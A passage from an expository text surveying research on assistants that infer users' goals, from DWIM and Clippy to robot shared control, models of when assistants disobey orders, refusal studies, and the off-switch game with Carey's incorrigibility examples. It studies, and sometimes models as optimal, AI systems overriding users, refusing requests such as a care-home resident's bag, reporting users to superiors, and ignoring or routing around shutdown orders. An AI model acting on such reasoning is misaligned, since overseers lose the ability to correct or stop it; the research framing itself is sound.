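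According to the manual, the one exception is a correction that sets off something destructive before anyone can stop it, which had not yet happened. A popular story describes such an accident in a different program. According to the entry *DWIM* in the Jargon File, a glossary of hacker slang, Teitelman had added a similar feature to the command interpreter at the research center Xerox PARC. Someone there typed a command to delete old backup files. There weren't any, so the software interpreted the command as one to delete everything, and it deleted half a dozen or so files before the user stopped it. The glossary doesn't give a date or name the user, so this is best treated as folklore.

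The documented complaints are milder. Teitelman himself says that some people "reviled" DWIM. Gabriel and Steele report in *Evolution of Lisp* that users of a rival system, MacLisp, thought DWIM was tuned only to Teitelman's own typing mistakes. They joked that the name stood for "Do What Teitelman Means", and said that their own system followed the rule "Don't Do What I Didn't Mean." If they were right, DWIM had a misspecified model of its users, based on one man's mistakes.

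DWIM could also misread something the programmer had typed on purpose. *Medley for the Novice*, a beginner's guide, warns that DWIM might take a function called MY-FUNCTION for an attempt to subtract FUNCTION from MY. DWIM changed the stored program as well as the current run, so people didn't have to approve the same fix every day, but a wrong correction could also stay in the program.

Silently repairing an error can also do harm even when the guess about what was meant is right. *DWIM reference in Lisp In Small Pieces* (Daly, 2023) quotes a textbook passage that calls this kind of leniency "dangerous" because it hides errors that would otherwise be easy to detect. The programmer loses the information an error message would have provided. The harm appears later and elsewhere, so a designer who assigns values to outcomes one at a time can easily leave it out.

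### Lumière and the Office Assistant

A spelling mistake is at least easy to detect, because the program stops. Microsoft's Lumière project, which began in 1993, aimed to detect when spreadsheet users needed help but hadn't asked for it. *The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 1998) describes how the researchers first tested whether people could do this. Volunteers worked on tasks in Excel while experts in another room watched a copy of the screen and typed advice. The volunteers thought the advice came from an experimental help system.

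The experts could work out what people were trying to do, but they found it hard and were usually unsure. People read the advice carefully and often tried the feature it described, even when the advice was wrong. The expert then took this as a sign of having guessed correctly and sent more advice of the same kind. CLIPS, the system that combines words and movements, guards against a related error by not counting its own actions as evidence. That wouldn't have been enough here, because the misleading actions were the user's own. An assistant has to allow for the possibility that people are doing something only because the assistant suggested it.

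With practice, the experts became more cautious. They broke their advice into small steps and began it with phrases like "if you are trying to do x", which let the user discard a wrong guess without answering a question.

The Lumière prototype for Excel covered about 40 kinds of problem. It looked for signs such as searching through several menus, pausing after a burst of activity, or undoing a command, and gave recent actions more weight than old ones. It estimated what kind of help the user needed and, separately, how likely they were to want help at that moment. When the likelihood that they wanted help passed a threshold, a small window appeared with a suggestion. The user could adjust that threshold with a "volume control" in the window. If the user ignored the window, it displayed an apology and closed, and it didn't reappear until the likely help topics had changed.

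Little of Lumière reached the public. Microsoft based the Office Assistant in Office 97, best known for its paperclip character Clippy, on it. The shipped version covered far more goals, up to thousands in each program, but in much less depth. It kept no record of what the user already knew, looked at only the most recent actions, and ignored those when the user typed a question. Most importantly, it left out the part that decided when to interrupt, so the Bayesian system answered only when users asked for help.

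In an account on his website, *Lumiere Project*, Horvitz explains that the interruptions came from a fairly simple set of rules the Office team used to bring up the character with tips. When the researchers heard about this plan, they worried that it would distract people. They hoped that later versions would use their probabilities and their less intrusive windows instead.

Clippy's reputation for unwanted help is poor evidence against inferring goals from behavior, because its interruptions didn't depend on the inferred probabilities of what users wanted. The reputation isn't evidence for Lumière either, since Horvitz is describing cuts that others made to his own design, and he and his colleagues report no trial showing that their thresholds for offering help would have annoyed people less.

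### Direct control or delegation

The year Office 97 came out, Ben Shneiderman and Pattie Maes debated in public whether software should guess what users want. Shneiderman, of the University of Maryland, had coined the term "direct manipulation" for interfaces in which people point at what they want, see the result at once, and can reverse it. Maes, of the MIT Media Laboratory, built *software agents*, programs that learn a person's interests and act on them without waiting for an instruction. *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) contains excerpts from their exchanges at two conferences.

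Shneiderman's central concern was responsibility. He argued that people are willing to answer for the outcome when they understand what is on the screen and can predict what the software will do, and that they want to feel they did the job themselves. He showed a film browser that displayed about 1,500 films as dots. As users moved sliders for length or popularity, films outside the range they chose disappeared, so the software didn't have to guess what they liked.

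Maes replied that people were running out of attention. The web was too large and disorderly to lay out on a screen, it changed constantly, and many of its users had no training. She compared delegating to an agent to taking a car to a mechanic. She wouldn't want to repair the engine herself even if it had a perfect interface, and she didn't mind giving up control of the details. She said people choosing a film sometimes want to be couch potatoes and have something suggested to them.

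By the end, Maes and Shneiderman were closer than the title suggests. Maes said that agents complement a good interface but can't replace it, and that users must understand their agent and never feel out of control. Shneiderman conceded "half a point". He had no objection to software adapting out of sight if the controls still did what the user expected, just as a car engine adjusts to the temperature without changing what the pedal does.

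Maes had suggested that Shneiderman's autofocus camera was a kind of agent. The camera got an accidental test when a colleague used it to photograph the debate. When Shneiderman looked at the pictures, most of them were out of focus. The camera focused on whatever was in the center of the frame, but the photographer didn't know this and pointed it at the stage, so it focused on a poster in the background. The autofocus relied on people centering what they wanted to photograph, and this user hadn't. Someone who knew the rule could have put the speakers in the center.

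Shneiderman's objection is hard to fit into Horvitz's formula, which calculates the value of each decision separately. An assistant that acts at 96% confidence and asks at 94% may be making the best choice each time, but it will look erratic to the user. Horvitz cites the debate and tries to keep the advantages of both sides. His principles include letting users easily start and stop the automated help themselves, and LookOut would never act on its own if the user set it to manual.

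### Steering a robot arm together

Unlike LookOut, which could make its offer and then wait, a robot arm that is already moving has to respond many times a second. People with disabilities use such arms to eat or pick things up, often through a joystick that moves in only two directions. The joystick can't control every joint at once, so the user has to keep switching between modes, such as one for moving the hand and another for turning it. In *shared control*, the robot treats the joystick movements as evidence of what the person is reaching for and helps with the movement.

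An assistant could ask about a person's goal, but Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017) point out in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* that many goals lie on a continuum, such as where to put an object down or how large a bite to cut. They also cite research suggesting that having to state goals explicitly makes collaboration worse.

Anca Dragan and Siddhartha Srinivasa gave a widely used rule for combining the two sources of movement, known as *blending*. The robot predicts the most likely goal, works out how it would get there alone, and mixes that movement with the person's:

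movement = γ × the person's command + (1 − γ) × the robot's command

The person has full control at γ = 1, and the robot does at γ = 0. In most versions, γ falls as the robot becomes more confident in its prediction, so its help increases gradually.

Javdani and colleagues see two problems with this. First, nothing checks the mixture itself. If the person steers left around a glass and the robot would have gone right, an equal blend goes straight into the glass. Second, the robot doesn't help until it is confident about one goal, which may not happen until the person has almost reached it. In a task where people used the arm to pick up a bite of food with a fork, a robot working this way took 29.4 seconds on average to become confident enough, and it helped for only 31% of the time.

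Their own method models the task as a POMDP with a hidden goal. For each possible movement, the robot estimates how much effort would remain for each goal, then averages these estimates, weighted by each goal's probability. CLIPS chooses its actions in much the same way. Suppose the fork is 30 cm from the plate, with two bites 3 cm to either side of the center. Moving 20 cm straight ahead brings the fork almost 20 cm closer to both, so it is worth doing even if the robot doesn't know which bite the person wants. Once the fork is between the two, moving toward one takes it away from the other, and the robot has to wait for joystick input.

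Solving this POMDP exactly would take too long, so the researchers used a faster approximation called *hindsight optimization*, in which the robot plans as if it will learn the goal right after its next movement. Because this method assigns no value to gathering information, the robot will never ask a question or resist the joystick to see how the person reacts. That is reasonable here, because a person who is steering constantly supplies new evidence, but it would be a bad way to plan for someone who gives an instruction and leaves.

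### What people made of the help

Javdani and colleagues compared their method with blending in two tasks, picking up objects and the feeding task. In both, people finished faster and used the joystick less with the new method. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (2015), an earlier report on the object-grasping study, shows that the researchers had also expected people to prefer the new method. People had no significant preference for either method in the grasping task, but they did prefer the new one in the harder feeding task. They said it helped most early on, with turning the fork and getting it close to the food, which had been the slowest part.

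So people don't always prefer the faster system. Javdani and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Kim and colleagues in which robots that took over completely did the task well, but users often preferred more control. The two tasks suggest that this preference depends on how tedious the work is. Giving up control may also have effects that people don't notice. Gombolay and colleagues found in 2014 that people were willing to let a robot assign the work if this made the team run more smoothly. In 2017 they found that people were less aware of what was going on when the robot assigned the work.

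Helping with several goals at once isn't always faster either. In a third experiment by Javdani and colleagues, a person wrapped gifts while a robot stamped the boxes. When the robot used this approach, people spent less time idle and less time colliding with it. The results for total time were mixed, because a robot that waits until it is sure of the goal can then use a better motion planner and move faster.

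All these methods interpret the joystick as if the person were steering an ordinary arm with no help. Aronson and Short (2024) tested that assumption in *Intentional User Adaptation to Shared Control Assistance*. They had 24 people, mostly students, use arrow keys to steer a spiked ball into bubbles on a screen. The ball could cross the window in under a second. Each person played for a minute under direct control (γ = 1), a minute with an equal blend of direct control and assistance (γ = 0.5), and a minute in which the computer used the key presses only to infer which bubble the person wanted (γ = 0).

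Players popped significantly more bubbles with each increase in help. They pressed the keys less when the computer did all the steering, but not significantly less when it did half. Under direct control, they used tactics such as moving along diagonals or lining up several bubbles. When they shared control with the computer, many just aimed at the general area of a cluster and left the rest to it.

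That makes their key presses harder to interpret. A program that assumes people are steering alone can mistake someone who steers toward a cluster because the computer will handle the details for someone who wants a bubble in the middle. In a second study, in a public place, Aronson and Short had people use a robot to pick up a cup while its "assistance" pulled toward the wrong targets. People still picked up the cup by correcting for the pull. Being able to work around an assistant that has the wrong goal is good for safety in simple tasks, but it also means that a high success rate doesn't show that the assistant inferred the right goal.

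Aronson and Short conclude that designers should treat the assistance as part of the machine that the person is learning to operate. They suggest showing people the robot's current guess so that they can see how it is interpreting their movements.

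## When a goal-inferring assistant should disobey

LookOut and the robot arm had to infer what people wanted because nobody had given them an explicit order. When a person does give an order, the assistant can always follow it. If it acts on its own estimate of what the person wants instead, it will sometimes disobey.

Milli and colleagues study this choice in a model they call a *supervision POMDP*, in which a person repeatedly gives an assistant orders. It resembles an assistance game, except that the person acts only by giving orders and never adapts them to teach the assistant. Most of the analysis uses a simpler version in which each round brings a new set of options and the assistant's actions don't affect later rounds.

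An assistant's *obedience* in this game is the probability that it does what the person has just ordered. Its *autonomy advantage* is how much more reward it earns, on average, than it would by carrying out the order. A blindly obedient assistant has an obedience of 100% and an advantage of zero. Any assistant with a positive advantage must sometimes disobey, because it earns no extra reward when it obeys.

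Suppose nine out of ten customers at a coffee counter always prefer decaf and the tenth always prefers regular. Each customer names the right drink 80% of the time. The right drink is worth 1 and the wrong one 0, which makes β about 1.4. A new customer says "regular". By Bayes' rule, the probability that this customer prefers regular is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18), or 31%, so the assistant pours decaf. It also pours decaf for new customers who ask for it, so it gets 90% of first visits right, compared with 80% for an obedient assistant, an advantage of 0.1. Its obedience is 74%, the share of new customers who say "decaf".

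### What a correct model guarantees

Milli and colleagues prove that an assistant with a correct model does best by acting on the posterior mean, the average of all possible θ weighted by their posterior probabilities. The value of an action is a weighted sum of its features, so its average value across all possible θ equals its value under the average θ. This assistant's advantage over obeying is not negative in any round, because it can always choose to obey and does something else only if that is at least as good on average.

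The average covers everyone the assistant might meet, so some people can still be worse off than with an obedient assistant. At the counter, customers who prefer regular get the wrong drink on every first visit, whereas an obedient assistant would serve them correctly four times out of five.

The best assistant obeys every order only if the person is perfectly rational. If the person never makes a mistake, each order rules out every θ under which something else would have been better. The order is then best under every remaining θ, so it is also best on average. If the person does make mistakes, the assistant eventually knows θ well enough to recognize some of them and starts to disobey.

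In the long run, the assistant follows an order only if no other action is better. At the counter, its obedience settles at 80% and its advantage at 0.2. Any estimate that converges on the true θ leads to the same result, not only the posterior mean. The same reasoning would apply to an order to shut down, where wrongly refusing could matter far more than serving the wrong drink.

People who give worse orders eventually gain more from such an assistant, but they wait longer for the benefit. If customers named the right drink only 60% of the time, the advantage would rise to 0.4, but each order would multiply the odds of the drink it named by only 1.5, instead of 4. A customer's orders for regular would have to outnumber their orders for decaf by six, instead of two, to overcome the nine-to-one prior in favor of decaf.

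### The benefit of the doubt on a first order

Calculating the posterior mean can take a lot of computation, so designers often use the *maximum-likelihood estimate*, the θ that makes the person's orders most probable, ignoring any prior. When a new customer says "regular", the order has a probability of 80% if they prefer regular and 20% if they prefer decaf, so an assistant using maximum likelihood pours regular. An assistant using the posterior mean pours decaf the first time. If the customer asks for regular again, the posterior probability that they prefer it rises to 64%, and this assistant pours regular too.

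Milli and colleagues prove that, on the first order, the maximum-likelihood assistant is at least as obedient as any other assistant that acts on an estimate of θ. It obeys whenever at least one θ would make the ordered action the best. Multiplying that θ by a large enough number widens the gap between the ordered action and the rest until the order has a probability above 50%. A θ that favors another action makes that action more probable than the order, so the order's probability stays below 50%. The best-fitting θ therefore ranks the ordered action first. Larger multiples always fit slightly better, so designers have to limit the size of θ. An assistant that uses the posterior mean may disobey the first order, because a strong prior can outweigh any single order.

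The maximum-likelihood assistant doesn't give customers the benefit of the doubt for long. If a customer orders regular twice and then decaf, it pours regular the third time. Giving the benefit of the doubt also lowers its accuracy on first visits from 90% to 80%.

In return, the assistant can manage without an accurate β. At the counter, it pours whichever drink the customer has ordered more often, which is the same rule for any slip rate below half. The posterior-mean assistant is more sensitive to β. If it wrongly assumed that customers name the right drink 95% of the time, it would put the chance of regular at 68% after one order and pour regular. More generally, the noisily rational formula depends only on β multiplied by θ, so an error in β changes the estimated size of θ but not the ranking of the actions. This holds only if θ can be any size. With a short list of fixed goals, a wrong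 β can still lead an assistant to infer the wrong goal, as in the earlier example with options A and B.

### When the assistant doesn't know what matters

These guarantees assume that the assistant's model includes the features people care about. Suppose a car ranks routes only by travel time. Its owner can take a route of 20, 30 or 40 minutes, and always orders the 30-minute one because the other two cross a bridge that frightens them. The 20-minute route is best for an owner who likes short trips and the 40-minute route for one who likes long drives, so no weight on travel time puts the 30-minute route ahead of both. The car therefore treats a sensible order as a mistake, however often the owner repeats it.

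Milli and colleagues simulated the effect of such gaps. In each round, the assistant chose among ten actions, and the person cared about ten features. The researchers drew the features and their weights at random. The person was noisily rational, with a β of 0.5. Assistants that used maximum likelihood and the right features obeyed almost every order at first. As they learned, they obeyed less and their advantage rose toward the maximum.

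Assistants with missing features disobeyed more than they should have. Their advantage could be negative, so the person would have been better off with blind obedience. Assistants with extra, irrelevant features were more obedient than those with exactly the right features, and their advantage still reached the maximum eventually. Extra features give an assistant more ways to explain an order, and after enough orders it learns that the irrelevant features don't matter. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should include too many features rather than too few.

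### Testing for missing features

An assistant can use the first orders it receives to check its own model. If the model has the right features, a maximum-likelihood assistant that looks at one order by itself should almost always agree with that order. Milli and colleagues therefore have the assistant obey every order during a *burn-in* period. For each of these orders, it estimates θ from that order alone and checks whether it would have chosen the same action. If it nearly always agrees, it starts acting on its own estimates after the burn-in. Otherwise it keeps obeying. With a burn-in of ten orders, this assistant did better than the ordinary one when features were missing, and just as well when none were missing.

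The test is good at detecting a very incomplete model but not a nearly complete one. An assistant that knows only one of the ten features can rank an action best only if it has the highest or lowest value of that feature, so it will disagree with most orders and fail the test. An assistant that knows nine of the features will pass every time, because nine adjustable weights are enough to rank any of the ten actions above the others. The test also ends with the burn-in, so it can't detect a concern that first affects the person's orders later.

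*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a check that a robot can keep using. The robot estimates both θ, which represents what the person wants, and β, which measures how closely the person's actions fit θ. For example, a person pushes the robot's arm down to keep a cup close to the table, but the robot has no feature for distance from the table. The push looks like a poor choice under every θ the robot can consider, so its estimate of β falls and it learns little from the push.

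This check has a similar weakness. Bobu and colleagues note that a robot can mistake a preference outside its model for slight noise, especially if the model is very flexible. Each action may fit some θ, so the robot may need to see many actions before it finds that no single θ fits them all. Adding features, as Milli and colleagues advise, therefore makes an assistant more obedient but also makes the remaining gaps harder to detect. A low β doesn't make the robot obey, either. If the robot dismisses an order as noise, it relies more on its prior, rather than on the order as it would after failing the burn-in test.

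A robot can also ask about features that people may have neglected to show it. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) gives the example of someone teaching a robot to carry coffee across a table. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright, and its distance from a laptop varies between demonstrations. They may not care about the laptop, or they may have had too much else to think about. The robot compares how much each feature varies in the demonstrations with how much it varies in simulations where someone is, or isn't, trying to control it. It then tells the person which features it is unsure about and asks for more demonstrations. In a study with a real robot arm, people gave more informative demonstrations after this explanation than after no guidance or after just watching the robot. But the robot can only ask about features on its list of candidates.

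### Dangers the person cannot see

In the supervision game, the assistant disobeys because the person sometimes chooses badly, but there are other reasons to disobey. When a child accidentally switches a self-driving car to manual, the action is almost no evidence of what the owner wants. The car therefore has to identify who is giving the order, a problem that a model with only one person leaves out.

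A guide dog's handler may give a reasonable order without knowing that a car is approaching, which the dog can see. *The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (Hornig and Mirsky, 2026) models this situation as a game. The handler proposes a step, and the dog either allows it or blocks it. If the dog blocks it, they stay where they are. The handler can recognize a step that reaches the destination, but only the dog can tell which of the other steps are harmful. The dog gains a point for blocking a harmful step, and loses one for blocking a harmless step or allowing a harmful one.

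The dog's best strategy is to obey unless the step is harmful. It can refuse a harmful step without inferring the handler's goal, because it doesn't need to know where the handler is going or care whether they get there.

The game can still go wrong in what Hornig and Mirsky call a *safety trap*, a group of places from which no harmless step leads toward the destination. Because the scoring rewards the dog for blocking harmful orders, it can stay there forever collecting points while the handler gets nowhere. In an assistance game, where both share the handler's reward, the dog would gain nothing by staying. Hornig and Mirsky show that if the handler can reach the destination safely, and both play as well as possible, they will get there. But the game assumes that hazards don't move and that the dog never misses one. A real assistant makes mistakes, so every extra order in a safety trap is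 another chance for it to allow something harmful.

Some dangers become clear only if the assistant works out the person's plan. Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, describes a robot guide whose handler asks for a turn that is safe in itself but leads to a crossing the handler can't manage. The robot should suggest another route before they get there. To do this, it follows a procedure that Mirsky developed with Peter Stone:

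1. Keep track of standing goals, such as the handler's safety.
2. Work out what the handler wants now.
3. Work out how the handler plans to get it.
4. Check whether that plan conflicts with any of the goals.
5. If it does, suggest another plan, ask for clarification or, if necessary, refuse.

A robot guide that stops at a curb leaves the handler free to decide what to do next. Mirsky also counts bolder acts as intelligent disobedience, such as a grammar checker that corrects a serious error in a legal document after the user has dismissed the correction. This is much harder to justify, because a lawyer may have good reasons for unusual wording and the software changes the document against their wishes. To limit such behavior, Mirsky wants researchers to start with settings in which people and machines fully share their goals, define clearly when a machine may act on its own, and leave ultimate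 control with its human designers.

The third step, working out the person's plan, can lead to a wrong refusal. *ICRA Roboethics Challenge 2023 Intelligent Disobedience in an Elderly Care Home* (Paster, Rogers and colleagues, 2023) applies the procedure to Mohammed, an imagined resident with breathing problems and depression. He asks a robot to help him relax and fetch his bag from another room. The robot recognizes three ways to relax: chewing gum, meditation and smoking. It offers him gum, but he insists on the bag. The robot concludes that he wants a cigarette, refuses, and suggests meditating or talking to a nurse.

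Paster and colleagues acknowledge that the bag might contain a phone that Mohammed wants to use for entertainment. That option isn't on the robot's list, so the robot makes the same kind of error as the car that has no information about bridges. Insisting usually shows that someone means what they say, but here it makes the robot more certain that it should refuse. Paster and colleagues also admit that their method assumes Mohammed wants to protect his health above all, when he might prefer to smoke.

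### Reasons for refusing, and the right to overrule them

In *Sorry, I Can't Do That* (2015), Briggs and Scheutz described a mechanism that lets a robot reject an order and explain why. The robot checks whether it knows how to do the task, is physically able to do it, can do it now, and is obliged to by its role, and whether doing it would break any norm. IEEE Spectrum's *Researchers Teaching Robots How to Best Reject Orders from Humans* pointed out that letting a robot refuse orders that would damage it reverses the priority of two of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which put obedience above self-preservation.

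*Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues, 2026) argues that a refusal should always come with reasons, and that people should be able to overrule some refusals but not others. The table gives this position with examples from the paper.

| Reason for refusing | Example | Can the user overrule it? |
|---|---|---|
| The task is impossible | Making a sandwich when there is no food in the house | No |
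| Danger to the user | Crossing the road in front of a car | Yes |
| Danger to others | Endangering workers near an industrial robot | No |
| Damage to the machine | Driving a robot taxi off-road | In an emergency |
| The task is illegal or unethical | Making an illegal U-turn, or sending phishing emails | Yes |
| Efficiency | Cleaning up a spill that another robot is due to clean | In an emergency |

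To overrule a refusal, the user has to show that they have the authority and accept liability for what follows. If the objection is legal or ethical, they also have to discuss it with the machine.

The scheme is a sketch, and parts of it are inconsistent. In the table, users can overrule a refusal that protects only themselves, but elsewhere Slavkovik and colleagues give the robot guide dog as a case where the user should not have that choice. They don't let users overrule refusals that protect nearby workers, because the workers can't consent to the risk. People who receive phishing emails can't consent either, yet a user who accepts liability could make the machine send those emails.

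A user's right to overrule the assistant would solve a problem with inference. Suppose a customer at the coffee counter has ordered decaf ten times in a row and then switches to regular for good. If the assistant assumes that preferences never change, the customer has to order regular twelve times in a row before it pours any. If the customer had a right to overrule it, the assistant would have to pour regular on the second order, however little that order revealed about the customer's taste.

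### How people react to refusals

People seem to approve of refusals when the danger is obvious. Kuzmenko and Shvai (2025), in *When Robots Say No*, asked 54 people to read ten short scenarios in which someone gives a robot a risky order, such as lifting a crate too heavy for it. The robot obeyed, refused while expressing concern for people's safety, or refused and suggested an alternative, such as fetching a dolly. On a seven-point scale, average trust was 2.84 when it obeyed, 6.11 when it expressed concern and 6.20 when it suggested an alternative. Most participants were between 18 and 24 and lived in Ukraine. Every order was clearly risky, so the ratings don't show how people react to refusals they consider mistaken.

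Kuzmenko and Shvai also trained simulated robots to decide when to refuse. In familiar conditions, fewer than 2% of risky orders ended in harm, and the robots refused about 14 to 17 orders per session. With unfamiliar users and changes such as less accurate risk estimates, they refused about 26 to 31 orders per session, but 8–11% of risky orders still ended in harm. When the researchers removed the option to ask a question or suggest an alternative from one type of robot, its harm rate in familiar conditions rose from 1.7% to 5.0%.

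*When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a different study with the same main title, tested how people respond to a refusal when they can't see the reason for it. Thirty-eight people played a firefighting game with a robot teammate. When the player asked for help halfway through, the robot declined for 30 seconds because it was evacuating someone the player didn't know about. It told half the players only "I'm busy" and the others that it had to help someone evacuate first.

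Trust fell sharply in both groups, from about 8 out of 10 to 4.26 without the explanation and 4.74 with it. By the end of the game, it had recovered to 6.21 without the explanation and 7.89 with it. The difference was smaller on a longer questionnaire that players filled in before and after the game, where scores fell by 6.35 points without the explanation and 5.79 with it. "I'm busy" is a rather curt reply, so some of the benefit may have come from politeness. But the results suggest that designers shouldn't judge an explanation only by people's first reaction.

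An AI can also override a person by reporting to their superiors. In *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior*, Banks (2025) showed 28 interviewees seven invented conversations in which a chatbot broke a moral norm. In one, a military user asks whether the weather is suitable for an advance. The AI gives its advice but also sends it to senior officers without the user's approval. Interviewees criticized the AI in all seven conversations for failing to do its job and for dealing badly with people. An assistant that disobeys an order is open to both criticisms. In the military conversation, the AI also told the user that its analysis was superior and that the commander's approval was "inconsequential", so reactions to it may reflect its arrogance as well as its disobedience.

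## Shutdown orders as evidence

People rely on shutdown orders as a fallback when an assistant's judgment has failed. But almost any goal gives an assistant a reason to resist those orders, even if it has no survival instinct, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. As Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) asks whether uncertainty about the goal could give an assistant a reason to leave its off switch alone.

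### The off-switch game

The game has one person, one assistant and one action the assistant could take, such as booking a flight. The action is worth U to the person, where U is positive if the booking would leave them better off and negative if it would leave them worse off. The person knows U but can't state it explicitly. The assistant's goal is to do what is best for the person, but it has only a set of probabilities for U. The assistant moves first.

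| Assistant's move | Person's move | Value to both |
|---|---|---|
| Acts, bypassing the off switch | None | U |
| Switches itself off | None | 0 |
| Proposes the action and waits | Lets it go ahead | U |
| Proposes the action and waits | Presses the off switch | 0 |

A rational person lets the action go ahead if U is positive and presses the switch if U is negative. The assistant can therefore compare its moves in each case:

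- If U is positive, waiting earns U, the same as acting. Switching itself off earns nothing.
- If U is negative, waiting earns 0, the same as switching itself off. Acting does harm.

Waiting does as well as the better of the other two moves whatever U turns out to be, so it can't do worse than either on average. If the assistant thinks U could be positive or negative, waiting is strictly better on average, because each of the other moves does worse than waiting in one of those cases.

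Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that this is the same reasoning as a standard theorem about the value of information. Free information never makes a decision worse on average, because the decision-maker can ignore it, and it helps whenever it might change the decision. Here the person's choice reveals whether U is positive, which benefits even a very confident assistant. If the action gains or loses 10 and the assistant is 99% sure of a gain, acting immediately yields 9.8 on average, while waiting for the person's choice yields 9.9. This advantage shrinks to zero as the assistant becomes certain, so an assistant may stop deferring as it learns more.

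The argument works only if the assistant treats the person's choice as evidence about U. Suppose the assistant could be shut down by lightning rather than by a person. Lightning is as likely to stop a good plan as a bad one, so the average value of waiting for it lies between the average value of acting and zero, the value of switching off. Waiting is therefore no better on average than the better of those two options. The same is true of waiting for a person if the assistant treats their choice as unrelated to U, so it has no reason to wait.

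### When the person can be wrong

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. The average values are:

Act: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

Switch off: 0

Wait for a perfect judge: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Now suppose the person makes the right choice with probability q, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting gains 10 when the action is good and the person allows it, and loses 10 when the action is bad and the person allows it by mistake:

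Wait: 0.6 × q × 10 − 0.4 × (1 − q) × 10 = 10q − 4

This is more than 2 only if q is above 0.6. A person who is right 80% of the time raises the average from 2 to 4, while one who flips a coin lowers it to 1.

The threshold of 0.6 is also the assistant's own confidence that the action is good. Let p be that confidence, assumed to be above one half, let q be the probability that the person is right about the action, and let the possible gain and loss both be v. Acting is then worth (2p − 1)v and waiting for the person's decision is worth (p + q − 1)v, so waiting is better exactly when q is greater than p.

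Suppose the assistant believes an action has a 60% chance of being good. By Bayes' rule, if a person who is right 80% of the time presses the off switch, that probability falls to 27%, and the assistant agrees that it should stop. If the person is right only 55% of the time, the same order lowers the probability to 55%, and the assistant would still rather act. The assistant can work this out beforehand, so it asks the person only if an order to stop would change its decision.

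Real stakes are rarely equal, and people may be better at spotting good plans than bad ones. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) extends the analysis to any beliefs about U and any pattern of mistakes. To decide whether to wait, the assistant needs five numbers: the probability that the action is good, the average gain if it is, the average loss if it isn't, and how often the person is right in each case. Waiting is better than acting if correct stops prevent more harm than the benefit lost to mistaken stops.

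For example, an assistant might see a 95% chance of gaining 10 and a 5% chance of losing 100. If the possible gain and loss were equal, it would wait only for someone who is right at least 95% of the time. With these stakes, it would wait for someone who is right 66% of the time. This is encouraging, since people most need to stop an assistant when the possible harm is large, but it helps only if the assistant recognizes how large the harm could be.

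Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assumed instead that the person is noisily rational, and so makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) gives the exact threshold for waiting in this case when the assistant's beliefs about U follow a bell curve. The assistant waits as long as the absolute value of U's average is no more than β × variance / 2. (In the paper, β measures irrationality, the inverse of its meaning here, so the formula there divides the variance by 2β.) The threshold is lower when the person is less rational, so the assistant is less willing to wait. Suppose β is 1 and the assistant expects the action to be worth 1, with a standard deviation of 2 and therefore a variance of 4. The threshold is 2, so the assistant waits. If further evidence halves the standard deviation but leaves the average at 1, the threshold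 falls to 0.5 and the assistant acts without asking, although the person is as reliable as before.

An assistant should sometimes act without waiting for a person to decide whether to switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has little uncertainty about what it should do, and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving, so it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch.

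Making an assistant more uncertain than the evidence warrants makes it more willing to defer but less useful. In the worked case, an assistant that wrongly put its confidence at 50% would defer to anyone who is right more than half the time. With a person who is right 55% of the time, it would earn 1.5 instead of 2. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the same trade-off in simulations. An assistant was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and the loss from extra uncertainty was steeper when it had more actions to choose from.

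### Carey's faulty assistants

These results all assume that the assistant's probabilities are correct, but people want an off switch partly in case those probabilities are wrong. Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) shows what can happen when an assistant has a bug.

In Carey's example, the assistant chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action worth 2 − 52θ, which is 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. The person knows θ, but the assistant considers both values equally likely. In 10% of systems, a programmer has made a sign error, so the assistant calculates the risky action's value as 2 + 52θ, which is either 2 or 54. Both are greater than 1, so a faulty assistant takes the risky action whatever the person orders. It still treats the order as evidence about θ, but neither value of θ would change its decision.

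In half of the faulty systems, or 5% of all systems, θ is 1 and the person loses 50, which lowers the average by 2.5. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the other 95% of cases can add at most 1.9. The average is therefore negative whatever orders the person gives.

The loss of 2.5 remains even if the person can order a shutdown after the assistant has started the risky action but before it does any harm. A faulty assistant compares 0 for shutting down with 2 or 54 for carrying on, concludes that the order must be a mistake, and ignores it.

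Carey then hard-codes the assistant to shut down whenever it is told to, while it still infers what the person wants in every other respect. The person can now order the safe action, and order a shutdown if the assistant starts the risky one. A working assistant takes the safe action and earns 1, while a faulty one shuts down and earns 0, so the average is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. In this example, people are better off with an assistant that follows shutdown orders without interpreting them.

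The patch fails if the assistant can reach the risky outcome by a route that never gives the person a chance to order a shutdown. On the original route, the assistant would have to obey any shutdown order, and people occasionally give one by mistake. A faulty assistant therefore takes the other route, and the loss of 2.5 returns. This doesn't break the hard-coded rule, which applies only once an order is given.

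Carey considers two repairs. One is to give the assistant a large reward for shutting down, but then working assistants shut down too, making them useless. The other is *utility indifference*, an idea from Stuart Armstrong, in which shutting down gives the assistant the same reward it would have expected from carrying on. In a simple version, the result depends on trivial details. The patch works if avoiding the button would slightly reduce the assistant's reward, because the assistant then leaves the button alone. But if the assistant can gain slightly by avoiding the button, perhaps by putting the button's computing resources to another use, it does so and the average is negative again.

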